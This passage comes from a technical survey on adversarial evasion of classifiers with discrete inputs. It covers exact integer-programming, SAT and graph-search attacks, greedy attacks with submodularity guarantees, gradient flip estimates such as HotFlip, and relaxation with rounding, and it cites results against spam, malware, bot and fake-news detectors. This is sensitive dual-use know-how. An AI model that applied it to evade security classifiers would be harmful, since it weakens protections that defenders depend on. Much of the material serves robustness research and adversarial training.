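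On handwritten digits, with pixels allowed to change by 1% of their range, Gurobi solved every case for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, in 27 seconds on average. With 200 neurons per layer, the average was 777 seconds. With larger networks or larger permitted changes, most runs reached the 1,800-second time limit.

Khalil and colleagues therefore proposed a heuristic, IProp, which handles one layer at a time:

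1. Work out which output of each neuron in the last hidden layer would help the target class most.
2. Choose a modest goal for that layer. Keep the neurons that already have the desired output and add a few that don't, at first 5% of the layer's width.
3. Find outputs for the layer before it that meet as many of these goals as possible. If several do equally well, take the one closest to the present outputs, since it is likely to need the smallest change further down.
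4. Repeat down to the first hidden layer, then look for a permitted change to the input that produces the outputs wanted there.
5. Run the changed input through the whole network, keep it if the objective improves, and start again with a new goal. After five rounds without progress, halve the number of added neurons.

Each step of IProp is still an NP-hard problem, but it involves only one layer, and the solver usually finishes it in a few seconds. IProp came close to the optimal success rate on small networks. It beat a standard gradient attack on nearly all the networks tested. The gradient attack stopped improving at around 30 seconds, and IProp usually overtook it soon after.

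Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, strengthened the exact program by finding neurons whose output cannot change within the attacker's budget. The budget is an L1 distance, which for on/off inputs is the Hamming distance. With such inputs, one flip moves a first-layer neuron's sum by at most 2. If the sum is 30 and the attacker has ten flips, it stays at 10 or more, so the neuron's output is constant and the solver can drop its variable. If only eight first-layer neurons remain undecided, sums in the second layer can move by at most 16, which may settle more neurons there. The method also looks for pairs of neurons that cannot both take certain values. On networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, the strengthened program proved robustness to larger changes than earlier integer programs could within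 the same time limits.

### Satisfiability solvers

Because everything inside a binarised network is on or off, a SAT solver can also check whether an evasion exists. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a setting of on/off variables that meets a list of logical conditions. Each neuron becomes a counting rule that outputs +1 if at least a set number of its inputs agree with its weights. Expressing these rules takes many logical conditions, and much of the progress has come from handling them better.

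*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) saved work by doing only once the counting that several neurons share. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, the solver hit its 90-minute limit with the plain encoding and finished in 11 minutes with the shared one. For a traffic-sign classifier with 2,352 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons, the time fell from about 10 minutes to about 4. The solver had to find any input that gave two classes a high score at once, without having to stay close to an original input. The score thresholds were specific to each network, which is why the larger network was quicker.

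*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) builds the counting rules into the solver itself. Its solver, MiniSatCS, was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones on a digit classifier with 18,000 non-zero weights and 97% accuracy. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) does something similar in a more modern solver and also produces a proof that a separate program can check. The paper's reason for adding proofs is that tools have repeatedly returned wrong answers in the annual neural-network verification competitions.

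### Graph search

In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) describe the attacker's options as a graph. Each point is a possible input, each arrow is one permitted change, and the arrow's weight is the cost of that change. The minimal evasion cost is the length of the shortest path from the original input to any input that evades the classifier. The graph can represent costs that no simple distance can, and it contains only inputs that the attacker could produce.

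The straightforward method is uniform-cost search, which visits inputs in order of their cost from the starting input. Allagan and colleagues used it on their phishing data. The search is exact, but it doesn't prioritize promising changes over ones that lead nowhere. A* search orders inputs by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first evasion that A* takes from its queue is optimal.

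Kulynych and colleagues use the distance to the decision boundary in continuous space as this estimate. It never overestimates, because the continuous attacker can make any change the real one can. For a linear classifier it is the gap divided by the best score reduction per unit of cost, which is 2 in the five-word filter from the opening example.

| First flip | Cost so far | Gap left | Estimated cost to come | Estimated total |
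|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete "free" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| delete "click" | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| add "meeting" | 1 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| add "regards" | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| delete "prize" | 5 | none | 0 | 5.0 |

A* continues from "free" and finds that also deleting "click" evades the filter at a total cost of 2. It still has to explore further from "click" and "meeting", because their estimates are below 2, but not from "regards", because no route through it can cost less than 2.

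Weighted A* multiplies the estimate of the remaining cost by a factor ε greater than 1, so the search explores inputs that appear close to the boundary sooner. The evasion it returns has a cost of at most ε times the minimum.

Kulynych and colleagues tried this on a detector of Twitter bots, a logistic regression (a linear classifier) with 88% accuracy. They divided each numerical feature, such as account age, into 20 ranges. A single change moved one feature to a neighbouring range, or added or removed one of the apps the account posted from. The detector flagged 41 of the 129 accounts in the test set as bots. On average, it took 2.2 changes to evade the detector and 3.9 to make it at least 75% confident that the account was human.

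A* explored up to 32 times fewer inputs than uniform-cost search, but uniform-cost search sometimes finished first because A* also had to compute estimates of the remaining cost. Weighted A* with ε = 5 ran about a thousand times faster. When the attack only had to flip the label, weighted A* found a minimal-cost evasion every time, for every ε up to 10. In the high-confidence attack, its evasions cost at most 1.2 times the minimum.

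The method depends on a good estimate. When Kulynych and colleagues measured distance by L∞, each change cost 1 but the estimate averaged only 0.059, so it barely guided A*, which behaved like uniform-cost search. For non-linear classifiers, the exact continuous distance can itself be NP-hard to compute. They tried a linear approximation on an SVM with a curved boundary. The approximation can overestimate the distance, which removes the guarantee of a minimal evasion, but every evasion found with it in their test was minimal.

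### Continuous robustness is a poor guide to discrete robustness

The continuous distance is more often used as a measure of robustness in its own right. For the Twitter detector, the true minimal cost was up to 26 times the continuous distance in the basic attack and up to 486 times in the high-confidence one. Part of this gap comes from requiring whole steps, since an account just above the threshold needs only a tiny fractional change but at least one whole step. The ratios also reflect a difference in how cost is measured. In the one-hot encoding, moving a feature to a distant range is no farther than moving it to the next one, while the cost in the graph includes every range in between.

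The error in the continuous distance varies between classifiers, so a defender can't reliably use that distance to rank them. Suppose two filters each have a gap of 2 and a largest weight of 2, so the continuous distance is 1 for both. In the first, the message contains the word with that weight, and deleting it is enough. In the second, the message doesn't contain that word, and the words it does contain weigh 0.1 each, so the attacker has to delete 20 of them. The continuous attacker evades the second filter by reducing the absent word's feature from 0 to −1. Keeping features between 0 and 1 removes this particular error and gives the correct answer of 20, but makes the calculation slightly harder.

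### What makes an instance slow

The difficulty of solving an instance exactly depends less on the number of features than on how many of them could affect the outcome. Freezing four fifths of the features sped up attacks on tree ensembles, and a first-layer neuron adds no difficulty for the solver if ten flips cannot change its output, however many inputs it has.

Interaction between features matters more. Without it, sorting or a knapsack algorithm would find the best evasion. In tree ensembles, interaction comes from features that many trees share, and in networks it comes from every neuron that combines inputs. Doubling the width of Khalil and colleagues' small network multiplied the solving time by 29, with the 784 pixels and the budget unchanged.

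The search also takes longer when the minimal change is larger, because fewer combinations can be ruled out early. For the Twitter detector, going from 2.2 changes to 3.9 made the search up to 100 times slower. With a fixed budget, the search is slow when the budget is close to the true minimum, because a much larger budget leaves many evasions to find and a much smaller one is easy to rule out. *Inter-Neuron Factoring* reports that SAT solvers have the same difficulty with questions near the border between solvable and unsolvable.

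Hardening a model can therefore make its robustness harder to measure, but it doesn't always. Chen and colleagues timed Kantchelian's program on ordinary and robustly trained ensembles for the same nine tasks. Robust training made the program slower on the three image tasks and web spam, which have hundreds of features, and faster on the five tasks with fewer. On the two-digit task, the time rose from 23 seconds to 92. The solver never finished on Kantchelian and colleagues' own hardened ensemble, so that ensemble's record Hamming distance is only an upper bound. Closer evasions that the solver didn't find may account for part of the apparent gain in robustness.

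## When does a greedy attack come with a guarantee?

A greedy attack makes whichever single change helps most, then repeats. It finds the optimum with a linear score and equal costs, but gets stuck on the two-tree filter of the previous section. For some non-linear scores, it may miss the optimum but always achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible gain.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers usually state the theory for an attacker who raises the score of a target label, such as "legitimate". Lowering a spam score is the same problem with the sign reversed. For a set S of features, let f(S) be the highest target score the attacker can reach by changing only features in S. The attacker need not change every feature in S, so adding features to S never lowers f(S), which means f is monotone for any classifier.

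The function f is submodular if a feature never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Whenever T contains S and feature i is in neither,

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

Suppose a filter adds 0.3 to a message's legitimate score if the message contains "meeting" or "agenda". Adding "agenda" raises the score by 0.3 if the message has neither word, but by nothing if it already contains "meeting", so returns diminish. The filter in the first section that adds points for either of two words has increasing returns, because deleting one word doesn't change the score unless the attacker also deletes the other.

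### Why greedy selection achieves 63% of the best gain

Suppose the attacker may change m features, and f is submodular. Let R be the difference between the best score that m changes can reach and the score the greedy attack has reached so far.

1. Adding all m features of the best attack to the current set would raise f by at least R, because f is monotone.
2. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of these features on its own sum to at least the gain from adding them together, and so to at least R.
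3. At least one of the m features therefore gains R/m or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much.
4. Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of R. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original difference remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.368.

The greedy attack therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best gain. The guarantee is 75% for two changes and 65% for ten. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this bound in 1978, and Kia (2025) surveys the algorithms based on it.

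A small example comes close to the worst case. A classifier has nine detectors, and its target score is the number that fire, with the ninth counting as 0.1. Change A sets off detectors 1 to 4, B sets off 5 to 8, and C sets off 3 to 6 and the ninth. With two changes allowed, the greedy attacker picks C for a gain of 4.1 and then A or B for another 2, a total of 6.1, while A and B together would gain 8.

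Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in general. Choosing m changes that set off as many detectors as possible is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger fixed share of its optimum is NP-hard.

### A share of the gain is not a flip

Suppose the best attack raises the target score from 0.1 to 0.7, and the label flips at 0.5. The greedy attack achieves at least 63.2% of that 0.6 gain, or 0.379, so its score is guaranteed to reach only 0.479. It might therefore fail to flip the label even though the best attack succeeds. A flip is guaranteed only if the best attack reaches a score of at least 0.733.

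The greedy attack can make up the difference with a few extra changes. If the best attack uses 10 changes, the greedy attack is guaranteed to reach at least 0.491 after 10 and 0.512 after 11. When scores are whole numbers, the same reasoning bounds how many changes the greedy attack needs to evade the classifier, relative to the minimum. If m changes can close a gap of D points, with D at least 2, the greedy attack needs at most m·ln D changes, rounded up, because the remaining gap is then less than one point and must be zero. For example, if 10 changes can close a gap of 20 points, the greedy attack needs at most 30.

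A defender can use the guarantee to bound the strongest possible attack. If f is submodular and the greedy attack raises the score only from 0.1 to 0.3, no attack with the same budget can raise it by more than 0.2 ÷ 0.632 = 0.316. The score then stays below 0.42, so the label provably cannot flip within that budget.

### Two networks with diminishing returns

Lei and colleagues, who proved that attacks on text classifiers are NP-hard in general, also looked for networks where f is submodular. One is a convolutional network that turns each word into a vector and passes a set of filters over the text. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a window of neighbouring words, then applies a non-decreasing activation function such as max(0, z). The network keeps each filter's highest response in the text and adds these up using output weights.

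Their theorem states that f is submodular under these conditions:

- The network has no dropout, which randomly switches units off, and no softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.
- The windows do not overlap.
- No output weight is negative.
- The attacker uses only replacement words that do not lower any filter's weighted sum.

The proof relies on each filter's result being the maximum of its responses, so a new word adds only the amount, if any, by which its response exceeds the current highest. That highest response never falls as more words are replaced, so the gain from a given new word never grows. A sum of filter results with non-negative weights has the same property.

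This argument is valid if each window holds one word and each word has one possible replacement. The theorem is also stated for longer windows and for several replacements per word, but it is false in both cases.

With longer windows, the guarantee can fail even when all the conditions hold. For example, a filter that covers two words might respond with max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are 0 for the original words and 1 for their replacements. Replacing both words raises the response from 0 to 1, but replacing only one leaves it at 0, so a greedy attack finds no gain in either replacement. Lei and colleagues' appendix treats a window as a single unit, which is correct only if the budget counts windows rather than words.

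When a position has several possible replacements, the attacker can choose only one, even if different filters respond to different replacements. Suppose three filters each have an output weight of 1 and a window of one word. Position 1 has a replacement that activates filter 1, and position 2 has one that activates filter 2. Position 3 has two replacements, one that activates filters 1 and 2 and another that activates filter 3.

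| Positions the attacker may change | Best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

Letting the attack change position 1 adds nothing when position 3 is the only other position it can change, but adds 1 when it can also change position 2. The published proof compares attacks that use the same replacement at every position they share, but here the best attack on all three positions switches to the other word at position 3.

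The 63% guarantee can fail as a result. Suppose one position can take either a word that sets off ten filters worth 1 each or a word that sets off an eleventh filter worth 9. Ten other positions can each set off a different one of the ten filters, and another ten can each add 0.01 through a filter of their own. With 11 changes, the best attack uses the second word and sets off the ten filters from the ten other positions, for a score of 9 + 10 = 19. The greedy attack starts by changing the first position, for a score of 10. Adding any one of the next ten positions doesn't raise the score, because the first word already sets off all ten filters and switching to the second gives only 9 + 1 = 10. The attack therefore uses its other ten changes on the 0.01 gains and finishes at 10.1, which is 53% of the optimum.

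The theorem can be repaired for one-word windows by counting each pair of position and replacement as a separate item and allowing at most one item per position. The score is then submodular over sets of items, and a greedy attack that keeps every replacement it makes is guaranteed at least half of the best gain. The more elaborate continuous greedy algorithm raises the guarantee back to 1 − 1/e of the best gain.

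Lei and colleagues' other theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state h:

hₜ = φ(w·hₜ₋₁ + m·vₜ₋₁ + b).

Here v is the vector of the current word, m is a vector of weights, and the output is y times the last hidden state. The function f is submodular if the hidden state is a single number, w and y are positive, and the activation φ is concave and never decreases.

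A concave function flattens out, so increasing its input has less effect after earlier increases. For example, let φ(z) be z up to 1 and 1 beyond that, let w and y be 1, and let two replacements each add 0.8 to z. Either one alone raises the output from 0 to 0.8, but both raise it only to 1.

This theorem also holds when each position has several possible replacements, because each word affects the network only through the number m·v. The replacement with the largest m·v is therefore best, regardless of the changes at other positions. But the theorem's conditions are narrow. The common activation max(0, z) is not concave, sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs, and practical recurrent classifiers have hundreds of hidden units instead of one.

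### Weak submodularity

Many scores have returns that diminish only approximately. The submodularity ratio γ measures how far a score f departs from submodularity. If the attacker has already selected a set of features S, the total gain from adding each feature of a set A to S on its own can differ from the gain from adding all of A at once. The ratio γ is the smallest value, over all A and S, of the first quantity divided by the second. If γ is at least 1, f is submodular.

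The greedy attack then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language model output, gives the proof. It follows the one above, except that the separate gains now sum to at least γR instead of R, so each step closes at least γ/m of the remaining difference. The guarantee is 39% of the best gain for γ = 0.5 and under 10% for γ = 0.1. When two words matter only together, their separate gains are zero, so γ is 0 and there is no guarantee.

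Calculating γ exactly would mean comparing a huge number of sets, so *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) bounds it using the curvature of the score. The gradient gives a straight-line prediction of the score after a jump of length d. The paper's regularity condition requires the true score to fall short of this prediction by between (m/2)d² and (M/2)d², where m and M are here constants that describe the classifier. If m is positive, the score is strongly concave and γ is at least m/M. If m is zero or negative, the score can be straight or curve upward in places, and the bound is weaker.

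The bound is false when features can only switch between 0 and 1. Take the score 0.5a + 0.5b − (a − b)², where a and b both start at 0. Here m = 0 and M = 4, and the bound gives γ ≥ 1/8. Flipping either feature alone lowers the score to −0.5, so the attacker gains nothing, while flipping both raises it to 1. The true ratio is therefore 0. If features could take fractional values, the attacker could set either one alone to 1/4 and gain 0.0625, and the two separate gains would add up to exactly 1/8 of the joint gain. Wang, Han and colleagues build on a result about choosing variables for a statistical model, whose coefficients can be any size.

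They also tested whether more regular classifiers are easier to attack greedily. On intrusion reports, each a sequence of 20 steps with 1,103 possible actions per step, they trained an ordinary LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) and a version with only positive weights. The restriction lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7%. A gradient-guided greedy attack needed 1.71 changes on average against the ordinary network and 1.01 against the restricted one. But a full greedy search, given an hour per input, needed only one change on average against either. When one change is enough, trying each possible change on its own finds the optimum for any classifier, so these results provide little evidence on whether the guarantee matters.

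### Smoothness is not enough

Later papers by overlapping groups of researchers claim much broader guarantees. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues state that greedy exploration can certify robustness for any measurable classifier that meets a "mild smoothness constraint". In *AdvCat*, Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) object that earlier guarantees required classifiers with non-negative parameters, and extend their own to smooth classifiers in general, including most neural networks.

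Smoothness alone cannot give a useful guarantee unless P = NP. The 3-SAT clause "(not p) or q or r" corresponds to the expression 1 − p(1 − q)(1 − r), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the expressions for all the clauses in a formula gives a smooth score that equals 1 on binary inputs that satisfy the formula and 0 on all other binary inputs. Starting from an input that scores 0, an attack guaranteed to achieve any fixed share of the best possible gain would have to find a satisfying input whenever one exists.

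The general theorems avoid a contradiction in such cases only if their constants make the guarantee empty. The proof in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) also lets the on/off indicators take values between 0 and 1, so it has the same weakness as the bound for fractional features. A certificate from a greedy attack is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for γ. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead assesses robustness without running an attack, partly from how sensitive the classifier is to each feature.

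### Using gradients to shorten the greedy search

Computing f(S) can take many evaluations of the classifier, because the attacker may do best by undoing some earlier changes. A full greedy search tries each new feature with every subset of the features already selected. For 10 flips among 1,000 features, this takes about a million evaluations. An attacker who never undoes a change needs about 10,000, but can get a worse result unless every change helps regardless of the others.

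Lei and colleagues use the gradient to decide which words are worth trying. Each round of their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the target score with respect to every word's vector, and select the five words with the largest gradients.
2. Try every combination of replacements for these five words, including leaving some unchanged.
3. Keep the combination with the highest target score, then start again from the new text.

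The attack stops when the target score reaches 0.7 or it has replaced the permitted share of words. Because it tries five words together, it can find pairs that matter only together, as long as both words are among the five. The gradient may not reveal such a pair. In the two-word filter above, for example, the gradient of max(0, a + b − 1) is zero at the original text.

A search limited to a few words can also miss the best single change. Goundan and Schulz (2007) extended the greedy guarantees to algorithms that find only an approximately best element at each step. When f is submodular, a search that achieves at least half of the best available gain at every step reaches at least 39% of the optimum, by the same proof as for γ.

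In 2019 Lei and colleagues compared three attacks on a convolutional network. Plain greedy search replaced one word at a time, using the network's output to choose each replacement, while the pure gradient method chose replacements from a first-order estimate of their effect. The table gives the share of texts whose label each attack flipped when allowed to replace up to 20% of the words.

| Task | Plain greedy | Pure gradient | Gradient-guided greedy |
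|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The gradient-guided attack was also three to five times faster than plain greedy search. But the comparison was not entirely fair to plain greedy search, because the network applied 5% dropout when classifying, so its output varied randomly between evaluations. Lei and colleagues note that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement, whereas five replacements at once had a larger, clearer effect. The noise could also explain why plain greedy search flipped the classification of only slightly more news articles when it could replace 20% of the words (28.4%) than when it could replace 5% (26.2%).

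In their strongest attack, Lei and colleagues greedily rewrote whole sentences before replacing any words. On fake news, this reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 93.1% to 35.4% and reduced the accuracy of an LSTM with 512 hidden units from 93.3% to 16.5%. Retraining on altered texts raised the LSTM's accuracy under attack to 32.7%. Neither theorem covers these networks, because the convolutional network used dropout and the LSTM had far more than one hidden unit.

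Later tests reversed the ranking of plain and gradient-guided greedy search. Bao and colleagues compared the attacks on LSTM and convolutional classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Their plain greedy search was the full version, which reconsiders earlier changes. They also added a bandit search, which repeatedly tries the features with the largest gradients, favouring those that have raised the score most so far or been tried least.

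| Data | Changes allowed | Full greedy | Lei and colleagues' method | Bandit search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 6 | 97% | 78% | 97% |
| Intrusion reports | 5 | 80% | 59% | 92% |
| Malware reports, 5,000 on/off features | 14 | 88% | 67% | 91% |
| Health records | 6 | 84% | 94% | 94% |

With so few changes allowed, Lei and colleagues' method did worse on three of the four datasets, because it typically has to change more features before the label flips. The full greedy search did worst on the health records, where it took 482 seconds per input on average, so it may have run out of time on some inputs. The bandit search took 0.35 seconds on the same records, and it matched or beat the full greedy search on all four datasets, even though the full search is the one with the 1 − e^(−γ) guarantee.

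## How are gradients used when features cannot change by small amounts?

A gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes, but on/off features can only flip completely. Attackers can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of each flip, then make the flips that look best. They can also let features take fractional values, follow the gradient, and round the result to a valid input.

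### Estimating a flip

Flipping feature i changes it by 1 − 2xᵢ, which is +1 if the feature is off and −1 if it is on. Multiplying this by the partial derivative, the gradient's entry for that feature, gives an estimate of the effect on the score:

change in score ≈ (1 − 2xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For a neural network, one backward pass computes every partial derivative with about as much computation as running the network once or twice more. An attacker can therefore rank 10,000 flips without running the network 10,000 times. The factor 1 − 2xᵢ is needed because a feature's current value determines the only direction it can move. In the five-word filter, the derivative for "prize" is 3 whether or not the message contains the word, but an attacker can remove those 3 points only if it does.

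The estimate is exact if the score is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. This is true of linear classifiers and of scores with products of different features, such as the first section's two-word filter, whose score falls only if the attacker deletes both words. So even exact estimates for single flips can mislead an attacker about combinations, and most attacks recompute the gradient after each flip.

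### Where the estimate goes wrong

Even the estimate for a single flip can be wrong if the score is not linear between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, 2x − 1), which is flat up to x = 1/2 and then rises. If x is 0, the derivative is 0, so the estimated change is 0, but flipping x to 1 raises the unit's output by 1. If x is 1, the derivative is 2, so the estimated change from flipping x to 0 is a fall of 2, but the output falls by only 1.

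A related problem is saturation, which occurs in many networks because the sigmoid function flattens out for large positive and negative inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, trained a small sigmoid network to output 1 only if both of its inputs were 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input was close to 0, the derivative was small, and they concluded that evasions would be harder to find there. This is true for small changes but misleading for flips, because changing the input (1, 0) to (1, 1) moves the output from about 0 to about 1 even though the gradient at (1, 0) is small.

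A sigmoid at the end of a network does less harm because it shrinks all the estimates by the same factor, leaving their order unchanged. At a raw score of 10, the factor is about 0.00005, and above about 17, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Attackers avoid this by taking the gradient of the raw score instead of the probability.

Zhang and colleagues use the gradient only to decide which flips to test. Their attack tries flipping each of the features with the largest derivatives separately, runs the classifier on each result and keeps the flip that lowers the score most. The descent can still reach a flat region where the gradient is zero and the classifier flags the input. They therefore run the attack twice, once from the malicious input and once from the nearest legitimate example, and keep the evasion closer to the malicious input.

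### Early attacks on images, apps and text

Papernot and colleagues' main attack was on a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. At each step, the attack computes the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel. It gives priority to pixels that raise the output for the target class and lower the total for the other classes. It then sets the chosen pixels to their maximum value, so each step is close to flipping a binary feature.

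Very few single pixels had both a positive derivative for the target class and a negative total derivative for the other classes, so the attack scores all 306,936 pairs of pixels. A pixel with a derivative of 5 for the target class fails the test alone if its total for the other classes is +0.1, but a second pixel with a total below −0.1 can offset that. The score for a pair is based on sums of the pixels' separate derivatives, so it misses effects that occur only when both pixels change. The attack produced the chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 per image.

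In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues applied the idea to Android apps with on/off features. At each step, they changed the feature whose derivative most favored evasion. According to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), the Drebin collection has 545,333 features, and an average app has 48 of them. An attacker who may only add features therefore has more than 545,000 options at every step, but can rank them all with one gradient instead of testing each one separately.

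In text, each character or word is a one-hot vector, so replacing character a with character b turns one entry off and another on. The network's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the estimated change in loss is the derivative for b's entry minus the derivative for a's. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate to find the replacement in a text that should increase the loss most, with one forward and one backward pass. It treats inserting or deleting a character as a series of replacements, because every later character in the word shifts by one place.

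HotFlip combines several changes with a beam search, which keeps the b most promising partial attacks at each step instead of only the best. It ranks each partial attack by the sum of the estimated effects of its changes, recomputing the gradient after every change. For r changes, the number of passes through the network grows as b·r. Testing every replacement directly would multiply the number of passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

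Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in an article and kept 10 partial attacks at a time. For more than 90% of the articles, it made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search, which keeps one partial attack, did worse, especially when the attack required high confidence. To reach 50% confidence in a wrong topic, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Researchers now use similar searches over tokens, the pieces of text that language models read, to attack those models.

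For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a faster version of the attack that makes all the flips estimated to be best at once, after a single backward pass. Training on these examples lowered the success rate of the full beam-search attack from 98.2% to 69.3%. They attribute much of the remaining success to the network having trained only against the faster, weaker attack.

### Fractional features and rounding

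The second family of attacks replaces each yes/no decision to flip a feature with a number between 0 and 1. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this for a network that labels each node of a graph using information from the node's neighbours. The attacker can add or remove edges, up to a set limit. A graph of 2,000 nodes has 1,999,000 possible edges, and each one gets a number sᵢ, the fraction of flip i to make.

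Each round takes a gradient step, then projects the result onto the nearest point that meets the limits. The projection subtracts the same number μ from every sᵢ and cuts the results off at 0 and 1, choosing μ so that the total equals the budget. If the total is already within the budget, μ is zero. Suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Then μ is 0.25, and subtracting it gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05. Cutting the last value off at 0 makes the total 1.

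The attacker then has to turn the fractions into flips. Threshold rounding flips every feature whose fraction is at least 0.5. Random rounding treats each fraction as a probability, so a feature with a fraction of 0.35 is flipped 35% of the time. The attacker can draw several candidates this way and keep the best one within the budget.

The A, B, C example shows how both threshold rounding and random rounding can fail. The score has to fall by 10, and the best fractional answer is all of A and a fifth of B. Threshold rounding drops B, and A alone lowers the score by only 9, so the classifier still flags the message. Random rounding always includes A and includes B with probability one fifth, so 20 draws have a 98.8% chance of producing at least one evasion, A and B at a cost of 10. It never finds the optimum, B and C at a cost of 8, because no draw includes C.

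How much rounding worsens the score depends on the score function. If the function is linear in each feature taken separately, the average score of the random draws equals the score of the fractional input. At least one possible draw must therefore score as well as the fractional input, although it may exceed the budget. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, where the fractional input may have a score that no discrete input comes close to. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best fractional input, so its result, unlike the relaxations in exact solvers, doesn't give a lower bound on the minimal evasion cost.

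Xu, Chen and colleagues tested their attack on Cora and Citeseer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations. The number of links the attacker could change was limited to 5% of the number in the graph. The attack took 200 gradient steps and drew 20 random candidates.

| Attack | Papers misclassified, Cora | Papers misclassified, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
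| Relaxed, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Relaxed, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

The relaxed attacks outperformed the greedy one on both graphs, by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Attacks that use the cross-entropy loss aim to lower confidence in the right label, while those that use the margin loss aim to increase a wrong label's lead over the right one.

### Flips and rounding compared on malware features

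Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, tried both families on the same network. The inputs were Windows programs, described by 22,761 on/off features that record which system functions a program calls. The attacker could only add features. Four attacks of 50 steps each kept whichever input gave the network the highest loss:

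- Two relaxed attacks moved every feature by 0.02 per step in the helpful direction, so a feature could just get from 0 to 1. One rounded at the end with a fixed threshold, and the other with a random threshold for each feature.
- One attack flipped, at every step, all the features whose estimates were at least the gradient's root-mean-square value.
- The last made only the flip with the best estimate at each step.

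Without an attack, the network missed 8.1% of the malware. The first three attacks raised this to 99.7%, but they could add any number of features, so the result gives little evidence about the fewest changes needed to evade the network. The one-flip attack, which could add at most 50 features, reached only 41.7%.

The attack's definition may explain part of that shortfall. At each step, it picks the flip it estimates to be best, even if that deletes one of the program's original features, and then restores the feature because deletions aren't allowed. This leaves the input unchanged, so the next step picks the same flip and the attack makes no further progress. Grosse and colleagues' method, which aims to raise the output for "benign", reached 99.7% on the same network.

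The choice of rounding mattered more when Al-Dujaili and colleagues used the attacks for training. Random rounding gave the network about 4 times as many distinct malicious vectors as ordinary training, and threshold rounding gave it about 2.6 times as many. When they attacked the trained networks with Grosse and colleagues' method, the one trained with random rounding missed 35.0% of the malware and the one trained with threshold rounding missed 99.2%.

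### Optimising probabilities

The attacker can put the randomness into the objective from the start instead of rounding randomly at the end. The attacker chooses a probability for each feature value and tries to improve the average score of inputs drawn from those probabilities. If the attacker draws the features independently, this average is linear in each feature's probability for any classifier. For an on/off feature, the slope is exactly the average effect of switching the feature on.

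Taking the slope of the average output with respect to each feature's probability removes both problems described above. If x is 1 with probability p, the average output of the unit max(0, 2x − 1) is p, so the slope is always 1, which is the true effect of changing x from 0 to 1. For the filter that adds 3 points for either of two words, suppose each word stays in the message with probability 0.9. The slope for each word is then 3(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, so the attack lowers both probabilities, and the slopes grow as the probabilities fall.

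Calculating the average exactly would mean running the classifier on every possible input, so attackers estimate it from random draws. A draw has no useful gradient, though, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves it unchanged. The Gumbel-softmax method gets around this. Adding a certain kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each value's probability and taking the largest result gives a draw with exactly the right probabilities. The method replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version that returns fractions:

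xⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ),

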